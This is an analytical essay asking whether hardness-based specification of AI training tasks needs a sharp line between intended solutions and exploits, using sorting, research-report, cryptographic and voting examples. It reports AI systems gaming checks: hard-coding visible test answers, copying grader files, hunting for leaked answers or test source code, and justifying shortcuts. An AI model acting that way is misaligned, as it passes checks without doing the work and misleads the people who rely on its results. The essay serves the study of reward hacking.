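# Does making exploits harder than the intended solution require a sharp line between the two?

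## What does it mean to make the intended solution easier than any exploit?

Developers train many AI systems by reward. The system produces an output (a program, an essay, a series of actions on a computer), something scores it, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers want to reward work that does what they meant, but they can only reward work that passes a check, which covers only part of what they meant.

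The *checker* decides whether an output passes. It can be a suite of automated tests, a human judge, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, or a reward model, which is a second AI system that predicts human ratings. An *accepted output* is any output that passes. It is an *intended solution* if it also does what the designer meant, and an *exploit* if it doesn't. A *loophole* is a gap in the checker that lets an exploit through.

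### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score by means its designer did not intend. Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the first standard account of it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using the running example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot may close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no messes, or make new messes to clean if it is rewarded for cleaning them up. In such cases, they wrote, the reward has some "clever 'easy' solution" that satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose.

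In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman and colleagues (2018) collected stories from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by keeping the best scorers of each generation and varying them at random. They also observed that it was often simpler for evolution to exploit a loophole in the score than to achieve the desired outcome. In one story, researchers used GenProg, a system that repairs software by this method, to fix a bug in a sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

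A solution can be an exploit even if the system had no motive to cheat and broke no explicit rule. NIST, the US standards agency, took this position in 2025 on cheating in AI evaluations. It said that when judging whether a test measures what it should, what matters is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or meant. GenProg's empty list is an exploit even though GenProg understood nothing.

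### Sorting ten lists

Suppose a designer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. The checker runs the program on ten lists, which whoever writes the program can see, and compares each result with the right answer, so returning an empty list, as GenProg's program did, would fail. At least two programs pass. One compares numbers and moves the smaller ones forward until the list is in order. The other stores the ten answers and prints the one that goes with the input. An eleventh list would expose the difference, but the checker has only ten. Nobody would dispute that the sorting program is an intended solution and the table of answers is an exploit.

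*Difficulty* means the resources needed to find and produce an output. Depending on the case, these may be computing steps, training steps, tool calls or hours of work, and an output can be easy on one measure and hard on another. Difficulty depends on who or what is doing the work as well as on the task. For example, a program that stores the answers takes ten lines, copied from the test file without any thought. A program that sorts takes about as many lines if the programming language has no built-in sort command, but somebody has to come up with a method and get it right. The exploit is therefore easier for a beginner to write, while the honest program may be easier for a programmer who knows a sorting routine by heart.

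Training tends to settle on the easiest output that passes. A system in training tries many outputs, and it finds easy ones sooner and more often because they take fewer correct steps in a row. Each time one passes, the reward makes the system more likely to produce it again. Once an exploit earns full marks, nothing in the score pushes the system towards a harder solution. For this reason, Amodei and colleagues expected that an agent that had found an easy way to get high reward would stick with it.

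Language models sometimes write tables of stored answers. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reproduces one from a small model that was supposed to write a function combining a list of words with another word. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had only two specific cases to handle, then hard-coded the answer to each. Its code passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built a detector on the premise that hacking occurs when exploiting the loophole is easier than solving the task. They cut a model's written reasoning short at various points and force it to answer. A model that can collect the reward after a small fraction of its reasoning is probably using a shortcut. One such shortcut was a correct answer that the researchers had disguised as the problem's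 ID number.

### Making exploits expensive

If training drifts towards whichever accepted output is easiest to produce, a designer can try to set a task whose easiest intended solution is easier to produce than any exploit. This idea has no settled name in the literature, so we can call it "hardness-based specification". The *hardness comparison* is the claim that a particular task's easiest exploit is harder to produce than its easiest intended solution.

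The main attraction of hardness-based specification is that it does not require a perfect checker. The developers of the Qwen language models doubt, in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), that anyone can build one. They argue that every checker is a proxy for what people want, and that people often cannot fully state what they want until a counterexample exposes an omission. They also argue that training against the proxy makes the two diverge further, so no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. Under hardness-based specification, the checker may have gaps, including some the designer knows about, provided that exploiting them takes more work than doing the job.

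The more familiar approach is to close loopholes one at a time. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied an energy model to score candidates. The evolutionary search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next run broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

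Patching has become far more systematic since then. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked leading models to cheat on tasks from five benchmarks and found exploits in about a fifth of them. Some tasks had several unrelated exploits, so blocking one left others open. Their automated cycle of attack and repair made successful attacks much rarer but did not eliminate them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suspects, in *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, that developers who fix hackable environments as they find them will leave the harder-to-catch hacks in place. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that agents often escalate when one route is blocked. If they can't find leaked answers on the web, they may go to the test's source code on GitHub, and if that is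 blocked too, they may look for copies elsewhere.

The two approaches overlap, since every patch removes an exploit and may raise the difficulty of the easiest one left. They differ in when the designer can stop. A designer who wants no exploits at all can never be sure of having finished, while one who relies on the hardness comparison can stop once the easiest remaining exploit is harder than the intended solution. The second standard seems much less demanding, but it covers every exploit, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a patcher only has to recognise the exploit in front of them.

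Designers already do some of this without the label. Amodei and colleagues listed several remedies, including combining several rewards, which may be harder to game together than singly, and keeping the agent from learning how its reward is produced. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long software projects, has checks that its designers try to write so that only a working implementation passes. When the task is to move an application to a newer version of Rails, a web framework, the checker queries the running application for its version instead of reading the configuration file. Editing a line in that file takes almost no effort. Making a running application report a false version takes more, though it could still take less than the move to the new version. Making an exploit harder is progress, but the intended solution is easier only if the exploit ends up requiring more effort than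 the honest work.

### What hidden lists do

In the sorting example, a designer can make storing answers much harder by having the checker test the program on twenty more lists, drawn at random after the program is finished. Each list has five whole numbers from 1 to 100, so there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible lists. To have even a one-in-two chance of passing all twenty tests, a program that stores answers must cover about 97% of these, or roughly 9.7 billion lists (0.97²⁰ is a little over a half). The sorting program needs no change. Storing answers was easier than sorting for a beginner when there were ten visible lists, but it is now far harder.

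Randomness also removed a shortcut in an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe. Researchers wanted to evolve small neural networks that could learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The highest-scoring networks ignored what the objects looked like. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score perfectly by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. This stopped working when the researchers shuffled the order.

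But hidden lists make only one exploit harder. If the program can open the file with the hidden answers, reading it is easy, and adding more lists does not help. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) therefore kept the hidden tests in *EvilGenie* out of the agent's reach until it had finished working. Even so, agents often combined a general method with some hacking and passed many of the hidden cases. Hidden tests also cannot separate honest programs from dishonest ones on their own. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may only have a bug, and *Countdown-Code* (2026), which uses such a split, does not count that failure alone as evidence of reward hacking. The tests change how hard each kind of program is to produce, but somebody still has to decide which kind a program is, and that is easy when the task is sorting.

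There is some evidence that the relative difficulty of exploits and intended solutions affects how often current models hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), the rate of hacking fell steadily as the experimenters made a planted answer file harder to find. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that exploits reappeared when honest completion took more work and the available exploits stayed the same. Difficulty is probably not the only factor, since models with the same opportunities hack at quite different rates. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, on a benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%, with several other companies' models in double figures. Training can evidently instil better or worse habits,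 but a designer who could make exploits harder would have less need to rely on those habits.

### A useful research report

If the task is instead to write a useful research report, the checker might be an expert who reads the report and accepts or rejects it, or a reward model that imitates such experts. To repeat what worked for sorting, the designer has to find the easiest intended solution and the easiest exploit, then compare how hard they are.

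A report that rests on invented sources is clearly an exploit. The designer can make this exploit harder by checking a random sample of the citations, much as the hidden lists made it harder to use stored answers. Other accepted reports are harder to classify. One summarises the existing work accurately but adds nothing to it, so a newcomer might find it very useful and a specialist might find it a waste of time. Another answers an easier question than the one the client had in mind, with a note on page two disclosing this. For a third, the system first chose the conclusion the reader would like best and then found sound evidence for it. Checking citations doesn't make any of these reports harder to produce, and whether the designer should want to make them harder depends on whether they are exploits.

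Surprise doesn't show whether a solution is an exploit either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Nobody had intended that move, but it was still an intended solution, because the designers wanted a program that won at Go and the rules of Go determine who has won. The paper also points out that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. An odd research report might be either, and it has no final score to settle which.

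In *Computational Complexity Theory*, the nearest thing to an official research programme on such tasks, AISI lists research advice among the tasks that lack a uniquely verifiable correct solution. AISI asks how to stop a system from choosing the harmful answers out of many plausible ones, but not how difficult an exploit is compared with the intended solution.

To achieve hardness-based specification on a task like this, someone would have to make exploits harder than honest work. Before asking whether anyone can do that, we need to know whether the comparison is well-posed, that is, whether "the easiest exploit" refers to anything definite. It clearly does for the sorting task. For the research report, the designer would first have to say which of the reports that satisfied the expert count as exploits.

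## Where does the comparison rely on a line between intended and unintended?

The hardness comparison relies on a labelling of outputs as intended or unintended, which is missing for the research report. Let x be a task, such as a programming assignment or a research question, and let y be an output, which the checker V accepts when V(x, y) = 1. A *labelling* sorts the accepted outputs for x into the intended solutions I and the exploits E. Every accepted output belongs to exactly one of these sets, so choosing I also determines E.

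The *cost* of an output is its difficulty for a given system, measured in a single resource such as hours of work. C(I) is the lowest cost at which the system can end up with something in I, and C(E) is the lowest cost at which it can end up with something in E. The hardness comparison is then

C(E) > C(I).

A designer will usually want a margin, since estimates of difficulty are rough and training does not always settle on the easiest output. This gives the stronger version, C(E) ≥ k × C(I), where k is a factor such as 2 or 10. If a task has no exploits, C(E) counts as infinite and the comparison holds trivially.

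Only the labelling of outputs as intended or unintended depends on what the designer meant. Anyone can run the checker, and anyone with enough patience can measure how much effort a particular output takes. But the checker returns 1 for every output in both sets, so it cannot supply the labels. Measuring the effort of "honest work" also requires these labels. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones, and Thaman had to separate honest runs from exploits before calculating either figure.

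### Exploits as the remainder

Definitions of reward hacking tend to describe exploits by what they lack. Dharna and colleagues define it as finding an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward". *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, defines it as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended engineering work. Applying either definition requires knowing what the designer intended, and any doubt about whether an output belongs in I is also a doubt about whether it belongs in E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same logic in its discussion of vagueness, where it argues that if the word "vague" is vague, so is "precise", because each is the complement of the other.

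The mathematical definitions take the line between intended and unintended as an input. A standard definition comes from Skalse and colleagues (2022), and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it. It uses two reward functions, R and R′, each of which gives an expected score to every policy, or rule for choosing actions. The pair is hackable if some policy π scores higher than another policy π′ under R but lower under R′. If R is the checker's score and R′ is what the designer wants, a system that switches from π′ to π gains reward while doing worse at the intended task.

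This definition is symmetric. Swapping R and R′ gives the same hackable pairs, so the definition doesn't identify which reward is the real goal. A theorem about pairs of rewards doesn't need to identify it, but a designer who has only a checker has only one of the two rewards. Wang and colleagues, who also start from Skalse's definition, say the true reward is often unavailable.

A designer could instead try to define exploits by listing forbidden methods. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has six categories of exploit, and a program assigns runs to them by applying fixed rules to a log of what the agent did. Some categories require little knowledge of intent. For example, rewriting the scoring script is tampering on almost any task. Other categories depend on intent. "Leakage" means taking answers from information outside the intended problem specification, and "special-casing" means fitting the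 visible checks while failing the intended general solution. Thaman also warns that the rules may miss new strategies from future models. A benchmark's exploit count may then be too low, but the problem is more serious for the hardness comparison. C(E) is the difficulty of the easiest exploit of any sort, so if the list omits that exploit, the estimate of C(E) will be too high.

Some blurred boundaries are harmless. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacks into those that exploit a badly chosen score and those that exploit a bug in the environment, and they call this boundary fuzzy. Both groups lie inside E, so moving a hack from one to the other does not change C(E).

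### Five research reports

Suppose a system could answer a research question with any of five reports, each of which would satisfy the expert who checks it. The difficulty of producing each report is invented for illustration.

| Accepted report | Cost in hours |
|---|---|
| Selective reporting of the best of 20 runs | 12 |
| A trivial variation on a known experiment | 15 |
| A sound small study | 20 |
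| Fabricated data | 60 |
| An ambitious new study | 80 |

Fabrication is hard because the expert asks for raw data and logs, and inventing consistent records takes a long time. The system can report selectively with little effort, by repeating a quick experiment and writing up only the best run. If the effect does not exist and each run has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, twenty runs give a 64% chance of at least one apparent success.

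Here is the comparison under three labellings.

| What counts as an exploit | C(E) | C(I) | Is C(E) > C(I)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 60 | 12 | Yes |
| Fabrication and selective reporting | 12 | 15 | No |
| Fabrication, selective reporting and the trivial variation | 12 | 20 | No |

Under the lenient labelling, the designer has done well, since the easiest exploit takes five times as much effort as the easiest intended solution. Under the other two, the easiest exploit takes less effort than any honest report. The reports, the checker and the effort each report takes are the same in all three rows.

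The answer can flip like this because the comparison is between two minimums. The set that contains the easiest accepted output has the lower minimum, so, ties aside, C(E) > C(I) holds exactly when that output is labelled an intended solution. There are 32 ways to label the five reports, and the comparison holds in the 16 that count selective reporting, the easiest of the five, as intended. It fails in the other 16.

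The other labels matter when the designer wants a margin. Suppose an exploit must take at least twice as much effort as the easiest intended solution. If selective reporting counts as intended, C(I) is 12 hours, so every exploit must take at least 24. The margin then holds only if the trivial variation and the small study are also intended solutions. In general, a margin of k depends on the label of every accepted output that takes less than k times the effort of the easiest one. A wider margin protects the designer against errors in measuring effort, but it depends on the labels of more outputs.

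Selective reporting is a *borderline output*, one that informed people could reasonably call either intended or unintended. Reporting only the best run is enough for a client who wants a working recipe, especially if the report includes the number of runs, but it misleads a client who wants to know whether the method works in general.

Borderline cases also turn up in practice. The audit in *OWE-Bench* excluded eleven of them from its count of exploit attempts, including one type in which the agent briefly edited a local build script, and it recorded ambiguous specification gaming separately. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair computer systems after failures, uses an AI judge and a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It classes scores of 0.3 and above as undesirable behaviour in general, and scores of 0.85 and above as exploits. An agent that deliberately restores a service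 temporarily, without a lasting fix, would typically fall in the exploit range. Thaman manually checked 50 runs that the rules in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* had flagged and found three false positives. All three were borderline cases in which the agent had listed the contents of a folder but had not used the answers in it.

These choices are reasonable for measuring how often models cheat, as long as readers can see them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that any report of exploit rates state its rule for deciding what counts as an exploit. If there are many runs, moving a few cases across the line changes a rate only slightly, but a minimum can change a lot when even one case moves. In the example, relabelling one report out of five lowers C(E) from 60 hours to 12.

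### What a search can reveal

A designer might hope to avoid labelling solutions as intended or unintended by training a system and seeing what it produces. The theory of search makes the result fairly clear.

*Universal search*, which Leonid Levin introduced in the early 1970s, is a general method for finding an output that passes a fast check. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, starts with a simple case. Someone who has two programs for a problem, and does not know which is faster, can run both at half speed and stop when either succeeds. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone. Universal search runs every possible program in this way, giving a program of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the computing time. The corresponding measure of difficulty, called Kt, is the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. A 10-bit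 program that runs for about 1,000 steps has a Kt of about 20, and the search finishes running it after roughly 2²⁰ steps, or a million.

Levin (2022) explains in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the search goes through candidates in increasing order of Kt, and that the running time includes the time to check the answer. Short outputs do not necessarily come first, since a short proof may be much harder to find than a long one. Kt is therefore a good model of difficulty in the hardness comparison, which also covers both finding an output and producing it.

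If the five research reports had the same order under Kt as they have in hours, the search would return the selective report under all three labellings, because it uses only the checker. An observer would learn which accepted output has the lowest Kt, but not whether it is an exploit. Universal search is too slow to use in this form. Real training is much messier, and what it finds depends on what the model can already do, but neither difference would show an observer whether an output is an exploit.

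The observation is still useful because the comparison without a margin depends only on whether the easiest accepted output is labeled intended or unintended. With a good enough search, the designer can find that output and debate its label.

Whether a run counts as an exploit can be disputed even when its answer is correct. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the agent had to filter a 50-megabyte service log and write out the ID numbers of certain records. The honest method took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 model took two, because it found a file of precomputed IDs meant for the grader and copied them. The answer was correct, and the benchmark recorded the run as both a success and an exploit, because its rules flag any reading of files in the folder that held the IDs. Both methods can produce the same list, so a labelling that distinguishes them has to be based on the whole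 run, not just the file the agent hands in.

The agents' reasoning did not settle the matter either. Among models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit justification, typically that the shortcut was a sensible way to save time. These justifications could be rationalisations, or a sign that the task never made clear which files were off limits.

### Tasks that nobody has seen yet

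The five reports all answered one question, and statements about hardness are problematic when they concern a single case. Hash functions in cryptography are a clear example. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Two different files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Many security systems rely on collisions being hard to find, but collisions must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints.

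Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that for any particular hash function, there is a short, fast program that outputs a collision, because the two colliding files can be written into the program. This program exists even if nobody can write it because nobody knows which files to include. It is therefore false that no fast program finds collisions in that function. In Rogaway's view, the function is secure because people are unable to find a collision.

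If a research question has even one exploit that would pass, some program prints that exploit almost instantly, and another does the same for the ambitious new study. If difficulty were measured only by the best program's running time, all five reports would be trivially easy to produce and the comparison would be meaningless.

Cryptographers traditionally address this by making claims about a large family of hash functions and choosing one at random. The attacker then needs a method that works across the family, so a stored collision for one member is of little use. The hidden lists in the sorting example worked the same way.

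Universal search offers another remedy. Under Kt, a stored answer adds to the length of the program, and each additional bit doubles the search time. Levin notes that this gives a single problem its own difficulty, so one can ask how hard it is to find a short proof of Fermat's theorem in particular. But that difficulty depends on the programming language. A language that needs twenty more bits for the same program makes the search about a million times longer.

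That would make the comparison work for one research question, but a designer trains a system to use it on others. The useful claim is that exploits are harder than intended solutions on nearly all the questions the system is likely to receive. This claim requires labelling solutions as intended or unintended for every one of those questions, including those nobody has asked yet. For sorting, one sentence covers all ten billion possible lists: the program should return the numbers it was given, in order.

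A sentence that separates intended from unintended conduct is harder to find for research, because the same conduct can be intended for one question and unintended for another. Making twenty attempts and reporting the best is exactly what a client wants when asking how tightly a set of shapes can fit into a box, but reporting the best of twenty trials is close to fraud when the question is whether a drug works. A committee that had agreed on labels for all five reports about the drug would therefore still have no label for the report about the box.

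Debate is a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with computing effort comparable to a dishonest opponent's. The theorem applies across a family of questions, and the paper defines the game using a probability distribution over questions and a set L, which contains every question whose correct answer is yes. L sorts every possible answer to every question into right and wrong before the debate starts. AISI observes that where there is no perfect answer, current theorems of this kind give no guarantees, and "the debate could output anything".

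### Proving that exploits are expensive

A designer who wants more than a guess about C(E) might look for a proof. Cryptographers usually can't prove outright that something is hard to compute, so they use *reductions*. A reduction turns any method for breaking a system into a method for solving another problem that people already believe is hard. If that problem is hard, then breaking the system is hard too.

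Suppose the task is to store a large file and return it on request. To save space, the designer keeps only the file's fingerprint, and the checker accepts any file whose fingerprint matches. Returning the original is the intended solution, and returning a different file with the same fingerprint is an exploit. An exploit has the same fingerprint as the original because it passes the check, and it is a different file by definition, so the two form a collision. Any method for producing exploits therefore also finds collisions with almost no extra work, which means that producing an exploit must take at least about as much computation as finding a collision. Returning the original takes very little computation, so the hardness comparison holds if collisions are hard to find.

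This argument also avoids the problem of stored collisions. Rogaway recommends stating such results as explicit recipes for turning any known attack on the system into a way to find a collision. The claim is then about what people can do, so an unknown program that could print a collision at once doesn't affect it.

Reductions can also be precise about quantities. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway proved a theorem about a common way of attaching a short code to a message so the recipient can confirm who sent it. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, applies their theorem to AES, a widely used cipher. If an attacker sees the codes for a billion one-kilobyte messages, the chance of forging a new one exceeds the insecurity of AES itself by at most 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion.

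In the file example, the reduction used the labelling at one step, where it assumed that an exploit is a different file from the original. Without that premise, the method might have returned the original, and there would be no collision. This is why, as Rogaway explains, work on provable security begins by defining when an attacker has succeeded.

For the research reports, a reduction would have to turn any method of writing exploits into a method for solving some hard problem. This might be possible if the only exploits are reports with fabricated data. The designer could have the laboratory instruments sign their readings cryptographically, so that anyone who invented readings would also have to forge signatures. But selective reporting would still take 12 hours, since every reading in that report is genuine. The proof would show that one sort of exploit is hard, and it would cover all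 exploits only under the lenient labelling. The same problem arises in cryptography when a definition is too narrow. Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* mentions a scheme that never reveals its secret key because it ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted.

Experiments need the line as much as proofs do. The designer could hire a team to look for easy exploits and treat its failure as evidence that none exist. But if the team comes back after a week with the selectively reported study, somebody has to decide whether the study counts as an exploit before they can say whether the team failed.

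## How do cryptography and voting theory draw the line?

Cryptographers often define a successful attack with a *security game*. Shoup's *Sequences of Games* (2004) describes this as a contest between an adversary, who tries to break a system, and a challenger, who runs it. The rules set what the adversary can see and which event counts as a win. The system is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power wins noticeably more often than the rules allow for luck.

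### Guessing which message

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can read it. The standard game has four steps:

1. The challenger makes a pair of keys and gives the public one to the adversary.
2. The adversary chooses two messages and hands them over.
3. The challenger flips a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and returns the result.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

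In many cryptographic definitions of security, an adversary tries to guess a hidden coin flip and wins if the guess is correct. Comparing the guess with the coin settles who won, so nobody has to ask what the designer would have wanted. Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure an adversary's advantage as the distance between its probability of winning and one half. An adversary who guesses correctly 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1.

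Cryptographers can analyse ElGamal encryption with this game. A toy version uses remainders after division by 23. The recipient picks a secret number, 5, and publishes the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9. The sender picks another secret number, 3, and sends the remainder of 2³, which is 8. Both can now compute the same mask, since 9³ and 8⁵ both leave a remainder of 16. To send the message 3, the sender multiplies it by 16 and transmits the remainder, 2. The recipient knows the mask and can undo the multiplication. An eavesdropper sees 9, 8 and 2, but not 16. With numbers this small, the eavesdropper could try every possible secret number, so real systems use much larger ones.

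The security proof assumes that nobody who sees the two public numbers can efficiently tell the true mask from a random one (the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption). Shoup first changes the game by replacing the true mask with a random one. The encrypted message then contains no information about the coin, so every adversary wins exactly half the time.

Now suppose some adversary wins the original game 60% of the time. Anyone can then test whether a number is a true mask by encrypting a message with it and seeing whether this adversary guesses correctly. That happens 60% of the time with true masks and 50% with random ones. The adversary would therefore give people a way to tell true masks from random ones, which the assumption rules out.

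Writing the winning condition still takes judgement. In a stronger version of the game, the adversary may also ask the challenger to decrypt messages. An adversary who asks for the decryption of the message in question wins at once, however good the encryption is, so the rules have to exclude this. Rogaway and Zhang (2018), in *Simplifying Game-Based Definitions*, point out that deciding which wins are trivial can be difficult. They cite work that distinguished four variants of this definition, only two of which were equivalent. They propose discarding a win only when the challenger's answer would be the same under every correctly working scheme.

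Sometimes the line depends on the application. If someone records an encrypted message and sends it again, one designer may regard this as an attack and another may not care. Rogaway and Zhang let the designer supply a set L of permitted reorderings, replays and omissions. Designers can disagree about L, much as clients disagree about selective reporting, but once chosen, L determines in advance whether each possible sequence of messages is permitted.

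### A millionfold gap

ElGamal's proof shows that an attack is infeasible if the assumption holds. Merkle's puzzles, an older scheme, are closer to hardness-based specification because their security criterion directly compares the attacker's work with the honest users' work and requires a margin between them. Two people want to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels* (Merkle, 1978) counts a method as a solution if finding the key takes the eavesdropper much more work than agreeing on it takes either person.

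Suppose n is 1,000,000. The first person writes a million puzzles, each containing a random ID and a key and taking about a million steps to solve. The second person picks one puzzle at random, solves it and sends back the ID. The first person looks up the key that goes with that ID, so both now have the key. Each has done about n steps of work.

The eavesdropper has all the puzzles and the ID, but can't tell which puzzle contains that ID without solving them. On average, this takes half a million puzzles at a million steps each, or 500 billion steps. Ignoring the factor of two, the eavesdropper does n² steps where the honest parties do n, a millionfold gap. At a million steps a second, the honest parties need about a second each, while the eavesdropper needs nearly six days.

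Six days is a short time to keep a secret. A larger n would extend it, but the first person would have to send more puzzles. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* concludes that the scheme is probably impractical, partly because of the amount of data.

A cleverer scheme of the same type could not do much better. In *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, Barak and Mahmoody (2008) studied methods whose only tool is a random oracle, an idealised hash function that people can query but not look inside. They proved that if the honest parties make n queries, an eavesdropper can find the key with about n². The best earlier attack needed about n⁶, so a scheme that took a billion queries to use might have taken 10⁵⁴ to break. The new attack would break it with about 10¹⁸. A designer can therefore have a clear line and still be unable to get a wide enough margin with the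 tools available. Schemes like ElGamal probably have much wider margins, but they rely on algebraic problems that someone may learn to solve.

### Lying on a ballot

Voting theorists study an unwanted act called *manipulation*, in which a voter submits a ballot that differs from their true preferences to get a result they prefer. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) gives an example with 209 voters and three options, in which a first place earns two points and a second place earns one.

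| Voters | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 104 | L, B, U |
| 98 | B, L, U |
| 7 | U, B, L |

If everyone votes honestly, B beats L by 307 points to 306. If two of L's supporters falsely rank B last, B drops to 305 and L wins. If everyone in both large groups falsely ranks the other group's favorite last, U wins with 216 points, although 202 of the 209 voters like U least. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates can be manipulated in some elections.

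The ballot "L, U, B" is a lie when one of these 104 voters submits it, but it would be honest from someone who really liked B least. An official counting the votes can't tell the difference, but the definition is still exact enough for a theorem because the theorists' model lists each voter's true ranking separately from the ballot.

In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed making manipulation hard to compute, since they could not make it impossible. They wanted voting methods that are "easy to use but hard to abuse" and compared this aim with cryptography. To be safe, they assumed the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote.

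Many common voting rules are easy to manipulate. A manipulating voter puts their favourite first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without stopping the favourite from winning. If no remaining candidate can fill the next place, no ballot the voter could cast would make the favourite win.

This procedure fails for second-order Copeland, a rule that resembles tie-breaks in chess tournaments. A candidate's score is the number of head-to-head contests they win, and ties go to the candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Moving one candidate up the ballot can therefore help a rival who beat that candidate. Counting the votes under this rule is easy, but Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful manipulation is *NP-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a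 fast method that solves every case of such a problem. With 20 candidates there are about 2.4 quintillion possible ballots, too many to try one by one.

### Hard in the worst case, easy in most

An NP-complete problem can still be easy most of the time, because NP-completeness only means that some cases are hard. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this and would have preferred a rule that was dependably hard to abuse, but they thought complexity theory could not yet prove that a rule met this standard.

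Conitzer and Sandholm showed in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (2006) that manipulating an election often takes little work. The manipulator fills in any ballot and calculates who would win. Then, for each other candidate, they try a ballot with that candidate first and the current winner last, stopping when the winner changes. With 20 candidates, this takes at most 20 counts. It succeeds whenever the manipulator can make either of exactly two candidates win, provided that moving a candidate from last place to first never hurts that candidate. In simulations, most manipulable elections under common rules met both conditions.

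They also mention a rule that would always be hard to manipulate because it counts a ballot only if it contains the solution to a difficult factoring problem. They reject it because ballots would no longer simply express support for candidates. The rule would also make honest voting just as hard, so it wouldn't make manipulation harder than honest voting.

*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* also reports that Toby Walsh found the single transferable vote easy to manipulate in experiments, although manipulating it is NP-complete. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a lower bound on how often a random election is manipulable, and concluded that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely. But their bound is tiny, and with four candidates and 100 voters the minimum probability it guarantees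 is less than one in 10²⁸. The short procedure and the experiments are much stronger reasons to doubt that computational hardness prevents manipulation.

*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) defends worst-case results as a first step, since a problem with no hard cases can't be hard in typical cases. That is right, but someone training an AI system needs exploits to be hard on nearly every task.

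*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a lie gains instead of how hard it is to find. The measure is the number of extra copies of an honest ballot a voter would need to do at least as well as with their best lie. Under the Borda count, the points system in the example, that number is, in the worst case, the number of candidates minus two. With four candidates, two extra honest votes are enough, however many people vote. Under instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, an electorate of 1,001 might require 1,000. The Borda count is easy to manipulate by the simple procedure above, but in large electorates the most a lie can gain is far smaller than under instant-runoff voting. Voting theorists could switch to this measure without redefining manipulation, because their models already included voters' true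 preferences.

### What a proof checker accepts

Mathematicians can get a very clear answer about whether a proof is correct by writing it in Lean, a programming language for theorems and proofs, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written several versions of the kernel, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. If they all accept a proof, the formal statement is true, however long or strange the argument. When the goal is only to prove that statement, nobody has to decide whether the method was honest.

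A kernel can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what its author intended. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations that checked it certified "both the statement and the proof".

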